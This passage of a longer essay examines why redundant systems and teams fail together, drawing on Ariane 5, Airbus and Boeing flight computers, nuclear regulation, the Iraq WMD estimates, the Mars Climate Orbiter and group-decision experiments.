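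The baseline wrongly assumes that all tests of a problem are equally hard, so some of the shortfall comes from the effect of hard cases that Eckhardt and Lee described. Nogueira and colleagues tried to allow for this by analysing ordinary inputs and edge cases separately. Programs still failed together more often than the baseline predicts on ordinary inputs, and even more so on edge cases such as the largest permitted input. Programs from the same model resembled each other most on these edge cases.

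They also read about 650 faulty programs from fifteen of the problems. On one problem, 34 programs failed in sixteen different patterns, but most of these failures had the same cause. The task was to work out how values on a grid were connected, and the programs relied on totals such as the size of the grid without looking at how the values were arranged. Two models produced 17 of the 34 programs.

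## Backup computers in rockets, airliners and nuclear plants

None of the programs in those experiments controlled real equipment. Rockets, airliners and reactors have duplicate computers because lives or large sums of money depend on them, and their designers have to judge how much safety the duplicates add. When one cause stops several redundant parts, engineers call it a common-cause failure, or common-mode failure. A well-documented example is the loss of the European rocket Ariane 5 on its first flight, on 4 June 1996.

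### Ariane 5 flight 501

The Ariane 5 rocket steered using an inertial reference system, which calculated its attitude and movement from gyroscopes and accelerometers. It carried two of these systems, with identical hardware and software. One supplied data to the main computer while the other ran as a backup, ready to take over. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), by the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board, describes how both stopped within a twentieth of a second of each other.

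Part of the units' software aligned the sensors before launch. It had no use after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let engineers restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, and it had helped once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different countdown and did not need the feature, but the project kept it, presumably because nobody wanted to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

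This software calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the bias passed that limit. The conversion failed in the backup unit, which shut itself down, as its specification required after any such error. The active unit was running the same program and shut down for the same reason about 0.05 seconds later.

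The main computer could not switch to the backup, which had already stopped. The active unit was now transmitting a diagnostic pattern, which the main computer treated as flight data. The main computer then swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, broke up and destroyed itself.

Both units were in working order. The Board attributes the shutdown rule to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures. If a circuit breaks in one unit, it makes sense to shut that unit down and switch to the backup. But the backup has the same design errors as the main unit, and for such errors the Board would have preferred both units to keep sending their best estimates. The backup may even have contributed to the loss, since designers with only one unit would have had little reason to let it shut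 down in flight.

The engineers had known that such conversions could fail. An analysis found seven variables at risk, and the programmers protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to keep the computer's workload below 80%, reasoning that these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. Partners at several levels of the project agreed to this decision, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the reasoning against a trajectory. The partners had also agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the units' specification.

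Several later checks could have exposed the mistake, but they relied on the same assumption. The supplier tested the units thoroughly against a specification that didn't include Ariane 5's trajectory. The team that simulated complete flights used software models instead of the real units, partly because it considered the units already fully qualified. Reviews involving all the major partners and outside experts missed the problem. The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 flight data would have revealed the problem.

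A second program by a separate team might have saved the rocket if that team had protected the horizontal bias variable against overflow. But the team would have worked from the same specification, which omitted the Ariane 5 trajectory and required the computer to shut down after an error. The Board mostly recommended testing with real equipment and flight data, and having reviewers examine the substance of an argument instead of confirming that someone had done a check.

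*Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023) describes a similar failure on the ground. A software fault at NATS, the British air traffic control company, shut down its main flight server and then the standby, which ran the same program. The outage affected up to 1,900 flights and 230,000 passengers.

### Counting shared failures

Engineers can include shared causes in a reliability calculation with the beta-factor model, which came out of nuclear safety studies in the 1970s. The model divides each part's failures into two groups. A fraction β comes from causes that stop all the parts together, and the rest strike each part independently. If each of three parts fails with probability Q, then to a close approximation

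P(all three fail) = βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that three separate failures coincide. Suppose each part fails 10% of the time and a tenth of those failures are shared. The first term is then 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the second is 0.09³ = 0.0007, for a total of about 1.1%, compared with 0.1% if all failures were independent.

| Number of parts | All fail, if independent | All fail, if 10% of failures are shared |
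|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 1.0% |

Extra parts reduce only the second term, so the total cannot fall below βQ, which is 1% here. A fourth part would therefore barely lower the total, but halving β would bring it down to about 0.6% with three parts.

Shared causes of failure matter more as parts become more reliable. If each part fails once in 1,000 demands, three independent parts will fail together once in a billion. With a β of 10%, they fail together about once in 10,000, or 100,000 times as often. The formula for the effective number of judges is a poor guide to these rare joint failures. In the example with a 10% failure rate, a β of 10% gives a correlation of only 0.09 between two parts, and the formula counts three such parts as worth 2.5 independent ones, yet all three fail together eleven times as often as independent parts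 would.

Analysts estimate β from records of failed pumps, valves, sensors and similar equipment, and for hardware they often use values between 1% and 10%. Parts with the same weakness may fail months apart, so their failures can look unrelated in the records. The model also makes the crude assumption that a shared cause always stops every part. More elaborate models have extra parameters for causes that stop only some of the parts, such as two out of three.

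β is harder to apply to software. Identical programs share every design fault and, given practically identical inputs, tend to fail together, so β for such faults is close to 1. Ariane's backup gave good protection against a broken gyroscope but none against a faulty data conversion, because it ran the same software. When the programs differ, β is presumably lower, but there is no large set of comparable failures from which to estimate it.

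### Airbus: two kinds of computer

An aircraft must keep flying even when its computers disagree. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, the designers' account of the Airbus system by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris, gives the safety target for catastrophic combinations of failures as a probability of one in a billion per flight hour.

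Each Airbus flight-control computer is two computers side by side. One commands the control surfaces and the other monitors it, using different software on hardware of basically the same design. If their results differ significantly, the pair disconnects itself and another pair takes over. Because one computer checks the other rather than voting with it, a fault goes undetected only if it makes both wrong in much the same way.

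The aircraft also has two types of computer, primary and secondary, designed by separate teams. On the A380 the two types use different processors and different tools for generating code. They also have different functional specifications, so a mistake in one specification is less likely to reach both types. The primary computers run the elaborate functions, including those that keep the aircraft within safe limits of speed and attitude. The secondary computers do a simpler job, which Traverse and colleagues expect to make them more robust.

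Keeping the teams apart was not enough to ensure that their hardware differed. Few companies now make suitable electronic components, so two teams choosing independently are increasingly likely to pick some of the same ones. Airbus therefore has the teams agree to use different components, which makes their choices less independent but gives the computers less in common. Traverse and colleagues call this a change from "random" to managed dissimilarity.

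The arrangement has worked at least once in service. On an A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and the temperature rose. The two elevator and aileron computers, the A320's equivalent of the primary type, stopped, and the other type of computer took over. A batch of the elevator and aileron computers contained a component that did not fully meet the required temperature range. Traverse and colleagues treat this as one of two cases that fully justify dissimilarity. It is good evidence for using different hardware, but it gives little indication of how often different software would save an aircraft from a programming error.

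In 2020, all three primary computers of an Airbus A330 failed almost simultaneously as a China Airlines flight from Shanghai touched down at Taipei, according to Ashmore and colleagues. The aircraft lost its ground spoilers, thrust reversers and automatic brakes, and the crew stopped it with the manual brakes about 30 feet from the end of the runway. Because the secondary computers were simpler, they did not make up for the lost functions. The software had supported more than 8.7 million flights with no similar event reported.

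### Boeing: one program on three processors

The Boeing 777, which entered service in 1995, has three primary flight computers, each with three computing lanes. All nine lanes calculate the same control laws. Each computer's lanes check one another, and the computer then compares its command with those of the other two and passes on the middle value (Bartley, 2001, *Boeing B-777*). The computers treat many sensor readings in the same way. If three radio altimeters report 200, 203 and 500 feet, the computers use 203 and the faulty reading does no harm. If two altimeters had the same fault and both reported 500, the computers would use that wrong value.

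*Design considerations in Boeing 777 fly-by-wire computers* (Yeh, 1998) describes the same threefold redundancy in the aircraft's electrical power, hydraulics and communication paths. The three lanes in each computer use processors from Intel, Motorola and AMD, which require three different compilers, the programs that translate source code into processor instructions. Boeing found about ten errors in each compiler, and apparently none in common.

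Boeing originally planned to use source code in three languages but, according to an account from the University of Bielefeld, chose a single source code after long study. Ashmore and colleagues write instead that different teams developed the software for the lanes, but they too attribute most of the dissimilarity to the processors and compilers. Bartley, a Boeing engineer, calls the nine lanes identical. The single-source account seems more likely to be right.

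Boeing had tried using separate teams on the 7J7, an earlier project that led to the 777's flight controls. Ashmore and colleagues, citing Yeh, report that the teams had to ask so many questions about the requirements that their independence was irreparably compromised. Any group working from an imperfect specification would have this problem. Bishop mentions a NASA experiment in which teams asked an average of 150 questions each. If a question reveals an ambiguity, the project has to give every team the same answer, or they may build programs that differ for legitimate reasons and cannot be compared. Each shared answer removes a possible error, but it also gives every team the same person's understanding of the problem.

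Other considerations also favored a single program. Boeing would have needed three teams of developers and three of verifiers, and would have had to maintain three programs for as long as the aircraft flew. Experiments like Knight and Leveson's had made the industry doubt that the gain would justify the added complexity. There was also a suggestion that supposedly dissimilar programs in earlier aircraft had been as much as 80% the same. The single program had about 250,000 lines, and The Seattle Times' *Computer With Wings* (1995) reports that the final version arrived 11 months late.

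Critics accused Boeing of defying the principles of dissimilar redundancy, but the Bielefeld account notes that the change actually raised Boeing's short-term costs. The two manufacturers ended up protecting against different faults:

| Possible source of a shared fault | Airbus primary and secondary computers | Boeing 777 lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | Different | Different |
| Compiler or coding tool | Different | Different |
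| Source code | Different | Same |
| Functional specification | Different | Same |

Boeing guards against a fault in the common program with a backup that does not use it. If all three flight computers fail, or the pilot disconnects them, electronics that are mainly analogue carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces. Cables also operate one pair of spoilers, and levers in the cockpit can adjust the horizontal stabiliser. The A320 also has a mechanical backup, for pitch and yaw, although Airbus does not count it towards meeting its safety targets.

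Faults can also enter before the channels divide. In August 2005 a 777 flying from Australia to Malaysia on autopilot suffered a serious upset. According to Johnson and Holloway, a software error had allowed the unit that supplies air and motion data to use an accelerometer already known to be faulty. The flight computers and the autopilot both used the resulting data, so agreement among the computers' nine lanes gave no warning that it was wrong.

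### Reactor protection and the American rules

A reactor protection system has an easier task than a flight computer because shutting the reactor down is nearly always safe. A false alarm costs money but doesn't endanger people, so one system can act without waiting for another to agree. Canada's CANDU reactors use two different computer systems that trigger separate shutdown mechanisms, and each can shut down the reactor without the other.

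Bishop's arithmetic shows the advantage of two programs that can each shut the reactor down over three that vote. Suppose each program has a 90% chance of being free of faults, and assume pessimistically that all faulty programs fail together. The three voting programs are unsafe if two or more are faulty, a probability of 2.8%. The two programs are unsafe only if both are faulty, a probability of 1%. The calculation assumes that faults in one program are independent of faults in another, and a mistake in a shared specification would undermine that assumption.

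In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set its basic policy on digital common-cause failure in 1993. Applicants had to assume that a shared software fault could disable the digital protection system, and work through the accidents in the plant's safety analysis on that assumption. If the fault would defeat a safety function, the plant needed a different way to perform that function or an equivalent one, and this backup had to be unlikely to fail from the same fault. The control room also needed independent displays and controls so that operators could start critical safety functions by hand. Because the NRC considered such failures unlikely, it allowed the analysis to use realistic assumptions instead of the very cautious ones required for ordinary design accidents.

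The NRC did not automatically accept separately written software as sufficient. In 2011 guidance quoted by Ashmore and colleagues, it warned that versions developed from the same requirements may not fail independently.

In August 2022 the NRC's staff proposed widening the policy, and the commissioners approved the change, with edits, in May 2023. Applicants can still follow the older approach, or they can omit a separate automatic backup if a risk analysis shows that a particular common-cause failure adds little to the plant's risk. The policy still requires the independent manual controls, although an applicant may propose an alternative that offers comparable safety. The staff revised its review guidance to match in 2024.

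The change lets plants spend less on backups for unimportant functions, which seems sensible. Its weakness is that a risk analysis must estimate how likely the shared software failure is, and there is less evidence for that number than for any other. An applicant can partly avoid this problem by assuming the software fails and showing that the consequences would be tolerable.

In 2026, the NRC's position on common-cause failure is still based on the 2023 policy. An executive order of May 2025 requires the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale and issue final rules by November 2026. The new rules would not automatically repeal the position, because it is a policy and not a regulation.

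### Sagan's objection

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding backups can make a system less safe. He was writing about proposals after the September 2001 attacks to post more guards at American nuclear sites, but he meant the argument to apply to machines too.

An added safeguard can bring in a new cause of failure that defeats the others. An extra guard, for example, might help a thief. If one guard in 1,000 would do so, a site with five guards has a 0.5% chance of employing such a person, and a site with twenty has a 2% chance. The same can happen with equipment. In 1966, a piece of zirconium plate fitted as a safety measure in the Fermi reactor near Detroit came loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

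People also work less carefully when they know that somebody else is checking. Suppose an inspector working alone misses 10% of defects. Two independent inspectors who were just as careful would together miss 1%. But if each relaxes and misses 30%, together they miss 9%, which is only slightly better than the one careful inspector. If each misses more than about 32%, the pair does worse than that inspector.

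Finally, Sagan argues that organisations may take greater risks because a backup is available. They may run equipment harder or accept worse conditions, which can cancel out the added safety.

Airliner makers use some of their redundancy for convenience. According to Bartley, airlines may fly a 777 for ten days with two of its nine lanes out of service, provided the two are in different computers, and for one day with an entire flight computer inoperative. The designers allow for this in advance. Traverse and colleagues say that three of the four computers used for pitch control on the A340-600 would meet the safety objectives. The fourth lets the aircraft take off with one computer out of order.

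Ashmore and colleagues report that Airbus built each program for the A320 to the most demanding civil standard of the time and treated the differences between programs as an additional precaution. To prevent careless work, no team was allowed to do less testing on the grounds that another team's program would catch its mistakes. To avoid introducing new causes of failure, engineers analyse how an added part might affect the rest of the system before they install it.

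These are good replies where designers can enforce them. Having a backup does not raise a computer's error rate, and a manufacturer can set a firm limit on flying with failed parts. Human reviewers are harder to control. The Ariane project had many layers of review, but it still left the inertial units out of its simulations because somebody else had already qualified them. Sagan's argument does not show that backups usually do harm, and the A320 that lost both computers of one type was plainly better off with the other type aboard. But his argument does mean that a calculation of joint failure should use people's error rates when they know about the backup, which may be higher than when they work alone.

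### What counts as independent

Engineers can inspect some kinds of separation directly. Two channels are not independent if they share a power supply, data link or sensor, or if one fire could destroy both. On the 777, each set of flight-control electronics has dedicated power systems with their own generators and batteries. Engineers cannot inspect the separation of software in a comparable way, and the standards call for an analysis of what the channels share. IEC 61508, a general international standard for safety-related electronics, requires developers to look for credible common causes of failure and take effective measures against them.

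For American reactors, a 1994 NRC method compares systems on six kinds of difference: design, equipment, function, people, measured signals and software. A second team of programmers adds differences only in people and software. Differences in function and signals probably matter more when the specification may be wrong. A system that shuts down a reactor when the pressure is too high can still work if the designers misunderstood how the temperature behaves. Bishop also suggests using diversity at this higher level, because separate programs may otherwise accurately follow the wrong specification.

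These industries rarely assume that two programs fail independently, which would let them multiply the programs' failure rates. DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, says the degree of dissimilarity between programs is usually impossible to measure, so developers use dissimilar programs as protection beyond what the standard's other procedures provide. Joint guidance from nuclear regulators in several countries, revised in 2022, takes a similar position and leaves the choice of methods to engineering judgement, with limited support from research. In the 1990s, British nuclear practice limited the reliability that could be claimed for a protection system whose channels all ran the same software. The best claim allowed was one failure in 100,000 demands, no matter how many channels the system had.

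## Specialist teams that missed the error: Iraq's weapons and the Mars Climate Orbiter

Governments try to guard against error by consulting several teams of people, much as Airbus does by using two types of computer. Before an important decision, several American intelligence agencies assess the same question and set out a joint view, with any dissents, in a National Intelligence Estimate. In October 2002, their joint view was that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion of March 2003, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and found no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart the nuclear programme after 1991, no stocks of biological weapons and no substantial stocks of chemical weapons.

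A presidential commission investigated the failure and found that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons, according to the Arms Control Association, an American non-profit group. Practically the only thing they got right was that Iraq had missiles that exceeded the United Nations' range limit.

### A shared starting point

The agencies had all learned the same lesson from underestimating Iraq's nuclear programme. In 1990 they thought Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered a large hidden programme that had come much closer to a weapon than almost anyone had expected, and analysts did not want to be surprised again. When UN inspections ended in 1998, they assumed that Iraq would start again, although by the end of 2000 they had seen no firm sign that it had.

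The commission accepted that Iraq's record gave the agencies reason for suspicion, but blamed them for letting it harden until analysts required proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Since Iraq was known for hiding things, they could treat missing or contrary evidence as a sign of successful hiding. An agency that reasons like this will reach the same conclusion whatever it sees, so its agreement with other agencies adds very little evidence. The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements.

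### The aluminium tubes

In 2001 US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy tubes made of a high-strength aluminium alloy. The CIA thought they were for gas centrifuges, machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas inside a fast-turning tube. The Department of Energy, which has the government's main group of nuclear experts, thought the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for 81-millimetre rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

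The US Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the recognised experts on conventional weapons, disagreed and said the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. This made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges, even though the centrifuge experts thought them a poor fit for that use. Each group was competent to judge only one of the two uses, so expertise alone could not settle the question. Comparing the tubes with Iraq's existing rockets would have done much to settle it, but the CIA treated the rocket explanation as a probable cover story.

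When the agencies met to agree on the text of the estimate, the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications, and the agency that analyses satellite images both sided with the CIA. Neither specialises in centrifuges or rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau sided with the Department of Energy.

| Agency | Were the tubes for centrifuges? | Was Iraq rebuilding its nuclear programme? |
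|---|---|---|
| CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency | Yes | Yes |
| National Security Agency and satellite-imagery agency | Yes | Yes |
| Department of Energy | No, probably rockets | Yes |
| State Department intelligence bureau | No, probably rockets | No |

Four agencies favored the centrifuge explanation and two did not. That count is a poor measure of how many people had examined the tubes and reached their own opinion, and there may have been few on either side.

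The Department of Energy's experts rejected the most important piece of evidence, the tubes, but accepted the main conclusion anyway. They relied on Iraq's attempts to buy magnets and balancing machines, its efforts to keep its nuclear staff together, activity at certain sites, and reports that it was seeking uranium in Africa. No other agency gave the uranium reports much weight, and those about Niger turned out to rest on forged documents. The majority for the main conclusion therefore included both people who found the tubes compelling and people who thought the tubes were irrelevant to it, so there was less agreement than the conclusions alone suggested.

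Some centrifuge experts supported the CIA's theory about the tubes. National Review reproduces an account, apparently by George Tenet, the CIA's director at the time, of a "red team" that the agency brought together to test the theory. Its members came from Oak Ridge National Laboratory and had built centrifuges themselves, and they thought the tubes more suitable for nuclear use than for anything else. The Iraq Survey Group also found the tubes' precision puzzling, since Iraq was accepting cruder ones for the same rockets. It attributed the precision largely to bureaucracy, which nobody could have discovered by examining the tubes. Engineers who feared a demanding boss, and had no time to find out why their rockets were inaccurate, had tightened the specifications.

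Still, the right answer was available before the war. The Arms Control Association's *IRAQ INTELLIGENCE FAILURES* reports that a Senate committee concluded in 2004 that the agencies' information had pointed to rockets. It adds that officials had played down the dissents in public. Brookings' *Technical Difficulties*, an article on the same inquiry, attributes much of the failure to naive technical judgements and simple numerical mistakes. A second specialist is good at finding mistakes like these. Here the second specialists had found the better explanation, but the procedure allowed everyone else to leave it as a minority opinion.

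### Curveball

Nearly all the agencies' information about Iraq's supposed mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The Defense Department staff who collected his reports did not vet him properly. CIA analysts trusted him too much because his stories matched what they already believed.

A source like this can mislead every agency that relies on it, just as one faulty sensor can feed bad data to every computer on an aircraft. Even if ten agencies read the same man's reports, they still have only one witness. Repetition made this harder to see, because the president received short intelligence articles every morning, and the commission noted that a steady run of them on one topic gives an impression of confirmation even when they all come from the same source.

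Some people at the CIA doubted Curveball. An officer warned Tenet by telephone against relying on him shortly before Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the United Nations, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*. Tenet and his deputy later said they did not recall such warnings. James Pavitt, who ran the CIA's clandestine service, said he had known about problems with handling the source but not that the biological weapons assessments depended mainly on Curveball. The analysts knew how much depended on him. Someone who connected the handling problems with that dependence would have had a strong reason to stop relying on him, but the doubts never reached Powell.

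The agencies also used a source they already knew was a fabricator. The Defense Intelligence Agency had distributed his information and did not make sure readers stopped using it, so it ended up in both the estimate and Powell's speech.

### The Mars Climate Orbiter

Unlike the Iraq analysts, who were all trying to answer the same question, the two groups working on the Mars Climate Orbiter had different jobs, and the mistake was in what one passed to the other. The orbiter was a $125 million weather satellite, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error*. Lockheed Martin Astronautics in Denver built and operated it, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California navigated it. It disappeared on 23 September 1999 while entering orbit around Mars.

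NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) explains how. The spacecraft controlled its orientation with spinning wheels. Sunlight pressing on its single, off-centre solar panel made the wheels build up momentum, and small thrusters fired occasionally so that the wheels could slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. Ground software calculated the size of each push, and JPL's navigators used the results to work out the spacecraft's path.

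The specification for this data required newton seconds, a metric unit of force multiplied by time. Lockheed Martin's ground software supplied pound-force seconds instead. The navigators' program read the numbers as newton seconds. Because one pound-force is about 4.45 newtons, every thruster firing delivered about 4.45 times as much impulse as the program counted.

A few such errors would have mattered little, but the thrusters fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators expected. The original plan was to turn the spacecraft over once a day, which would have cancelled the effect of the sunlight. Systems engineers dropped the daily turn as unnecessary, and nobody told the navigators how that would affect the trajectory.

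### Who noticed, and why nothing followed

For the first four months of the flight, formatting errors made the files unusable, so the navigators made their own estimates using thruster firing times they received by email. They began using the corrected files in April 1999, and within a week they noticed that the files understated the effect of the thrusters.

They could not easily tell by how much, because navigators measure a spacecraft's speed from the Doppler shift of its radio signal. The shift shows only movement towards or away from the Earth, and most of each push was sideways. The team discussed the problem informally and by email. JPL had a formal procedure, the "Incident, Surprise, Anomaly" report, but nobody filed one on this problem, and some team members did not know what the reports were for.

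As the spacecraft approached Mars, the navigators calculated its path in three ways. The version that used only Doppler data consistently put it closer to the planet than the others, and nobody resolved the difference. On 15 September they made the last planned correction, aiming for a closest approach of 226 kilometres. During the following week their estimate fell to between 150 and 170 kilometres. About an hour before the orbiter fired its main engine, the estimate was as low as 110 kilometres. NASA thought the orbiter could survive at 80 kilometres, but calculations after the loss put its closest approach at 57.

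The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre to raise the orbiter's path but had not prepared one, and there was no time left to send the commands and check the result. NASA's *Lost In Translation* (2009), a case study for the agency's staff, says that the team based its decision on worries about the schedule instead of weighing the risk. The orbiter had to be in position in time to relay signals from another spacecraft, the Mars Polar Lander.

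On 27 September, four days after the loss, the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies. The cause emerged two days later. It could have been found as early as April, and apparently the two groups only needed to discuss the problem seriously to find it.

Accounts differ on who was most to blame for the silence. NASA's board found that the navigators had not communicated their concerns effectively and that the spacecraft team had not understood them. Oberg (2000), in *Houston, we have a problem*, puts more of the blame on managers, who assumed that all was well unless somebody could prove otherwise and afterwards criticised the navigators for poor documentation. Both may be right, since people who expect to have to prove a problem are less likely to report a vague one. The navigators were also overstretched. Their small group was looking after three missions, and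 only the team leader and one other navigator were working on the Orbiter.

A lack of money was part of the reason. NASA's *Mars Program Independent Assessment Team Summary Report* (2000) estimates that the project, which included the Polar Lander, was underfunded by at least 30%, and calls its oversight, testing and independent analysis deficient. Donna Shirley, a former manager of the lander project, told Oberg that there had been nobody "to check and double-check".

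### Errors between two fields

Lockheed Martin's programmers were formally responsible for the mistake, because they should have followed the specification. But neither group could have found it by checking its own work in the usual way. The software's figures were correct in pound-force seconds, so a propulsion engineer would have seen nothing odd in them, and the navigators' calculations were correct for newton seconds. The false assumption was that both programs used the same units, which was not a question of propulsion or navigation. A team with one specialist per field has only one person to judge the claims in each field, and it may have nobody to judge an assumption that falls between fields.

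Space projects normally give this job to systems engineers, who make sure the parts work together. NASA's board found in its second report that the orbiter had no mission systems engineer during the flight. The board also found no evidence that anyone had tested the ground software from end to end. The navigators had joined shortly before launch, had not attended the design reviews, and assumed the orbiter was much like an earlier spacecraft they knew.

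The Polar Lander probably failed in a similar way that December. Its legs were designed to unfold during the descent, and sensors in them would detect the landing and switch off the engines. Such sensors often give a false signal when a mechanism moves, but the software was not required to ignore it. The engines probably stopped while the lander was still in the air, although NASA could not be certain because the lander sent no data during its descent. A system test could have revealed the problem, but the sensors were wired incorrectly for that test, and nobody repeated it with the right wiring.

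An integrator who understood both sides could have caught the orbiter's error in at least two ways. They could have read the program alongside its specification and noticed the different units, or compared the ground files with data from the spacecraft. The spacecraft's own software calculated the velocity changes correctly in metric units and sent them to Earth, but the navigators did not know this until long after launch. The two sets of figures would have persistently differed by a factor of about 4.45, which many engineers would recognise as the number of newtons in a pound-force. The board thought an early comparison of the spacecraft's figures with the tracking data might have exposed the problem.

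This is a real advantage of having one person or one AI model cover several fields, but it depends on the integrator being given the material from both sides and thinking to compare it. A model that wrote both programs would probably have used the same units in both, avoiding the mismatch. But if it had a wrong figure for the thrusters' strength, it might have used that figure in both programs. The programs would then have agreed, and only an outside measurement, such as the tracking data, could have revealed the error.

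### Hidden profiles

Psychologists have found a similar silence in small groups of students, where neither bureaucracy nor secrecy could explain it. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four to choose among three invented candidates for student president. Each candidate had sixteen attributes, which other students had rated beforehand. All three candidates had four bad attributes, but A had eight good ones while B and C had four each. The remaining attributes were neutral.

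In some groups, every member read all the facts. In the others, the researchers distributed the facts so that each member got a misleading picture. Each person read all four of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and no two members read the same good point. In one version, each person also read all four of B's good points and only one of the bad ones. Together, the four members could have reconstructed the complete profiles. Psychologists call this arrangement a hidden profile. The instructions warned everybody that other members might have information they lacked.

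Of the 18 groups whose members had read everything, 83% chose A, compared with 18% of the 38 groups with scattered information. Discussion made the misleading picture slightly worse. In the version that favoured B, the share of members who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards.

Stasser and Titus attribute this to which facts people bring up. A fact is more likely to be mentioned when four people know it than when only one does, because any of the four can mention it. People also tend to remember and repeat whatever supports the candidate they already prefer. After the discussions, members of the groups with scattered information remembered more of the winner's good points, most of which they had all read beforehand. They had learned little about the winner's bad points, which only one member in each group had known.

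The discussions added almost nothing to what a vote would have given. In 52 of the 56 groups that reached a decision, the winner was the candidate with the most support at the start, or one of two who were tied for the lead. All seven groups with scattered information that chose A had at least two members who preferred A from the beginning. The members' errors were correlated because they had read the same misleading selection of facts.

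The experiment also provides some evidence for having one person review all the information. Among the students who had read everything, 67% preferred A before any discussion, so one person with all the facts was much more likely to choose A than four people who had the same facts divided among them. After the discussion, 85% of these students preferred A, so adding more people helped once everyone had the information.

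The candidates were imaginary, and A was best only in having more of the qualities that students valued. The members also had to hand in their descriptions before they talked, so they may have left out some facts because they had forgotten them. Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008), in *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making*, list overload and biased memory among the known causes of the effect. They add that poor sharing harms a decision mainly when the facts known to only some members support a different answer from the facts known to all.

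Later work confirms that facts known to only some members matter. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts everyone knew, but the quality of their decisions depended only on how much they discussed the facts that not everyone knew. A meta-analysis of 72 studies found that teams that shared more information performed better, but that teams shared less when their members' knowledge overlapped less. This is a problem for teams of specialists, whose main value is that each member knows things the others don't.

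### Procedures that help

People are often advised to write down their judgements before a discussion, and this advice is also relevant to pooled medical diagnoses and debates between AI models. Doing so keeps first opinions from influencing one another, but it does not supply missing facts. The students in Stasser and Titus's experiment privately recorded their preferences and listed what they could remember about each candidate before they met, yet most groups whose information was scattered among their members still chose the wrong candidate. Nobody tested whether they would have done worse without the writing.

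What people write down and who reads it probably matter more. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, which summarises a 2004 review of the research, reports that people mention more of what only they know if someone has told them to recall the relevant facts before the meeting. It also recommends making members aware of each other's expertise. Specialists could sensibly extend this advice by each circulating a list of facts along with a conclusion, which would bring the group closer to the condition in which 83% succeeded. The Department of Energy's odd vote on Iraq would have been easier to spot in such a list.

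Disagreement is a less reliable remedy, because a group arguing over two wrong answers may not find the right one. The review found that groups whose members disagree share more information. Stasser and Titus had expected the same, and in one version of their experiment they split the initial support between B and C, both wrong answers. Only 12% of those groups chose A, compared with 24% when most members initially favoured B, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

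Groups share information better when they believe their question has an answer they can prove. In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups* (Stasser and Stewart, 1992), students discussed a murder mystery. Some groups believed they had enough evidence to solve it, while others believed they could only make a judgement. When the important clues were scattered among members, the groups that expected to solve it found the culprit more often. In the meta-analysis, such tasks also encouraged sharing, as did cooperation and a structured discussion. Whether the tubes matched Iraq's rockets was a question with a provable answer, but the agencies debated it as part of a much vaguer question about Iraq's intentions.

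Familiarity may also help. *Group composition and decision making*, by Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, describes another experiment with a criminal case. Groups of strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when each member had unique clues. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while people who knew each other pooled their information.

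NASA's recommendations for the Polar Lander, written while it was still on its way to Mars, are similar. The board wanted the navigators and spacecraft engineers to meet face to face, outside navigators to review the calculations, and the team to compare its main method with others. It also wanted anyone who raised a concern to be kept informed until somebody formally resolved it.

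## Second opinions in medicine

In medicine, researchers can count how often a second doctor catches what the first one missed, because doctors make similar judgements thousands of times, and in many cases the right answer is known or becomes known later. The mistakes over Iraq's tubes and the orbiter's thrusters were single events, so they cannot show how often a second opinion helps.

### Pooling doctors' diagnoses

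The Human Diagnosis Project, or Human Dx, is an online platform where doctors and medical students turn cases from their own practice into exercises for others. Each solver works alone, reads the patient's history and test results, and submits a ranked list of possible diagnoses. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used these lists to work out how well groups of doctors would have diagnosed the cases without discussion.

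The researchers took 1,572 cases that at least ten people had attempted and randomly picked ten attempts at each. They used one attempt to represent an individual doctor and formed groups of two to nine from the other nine. About 60% of the 2,069 participants were residents or fellows, who are qualified doctors still in training. The rest were split about equally between senior doctors and medical students.

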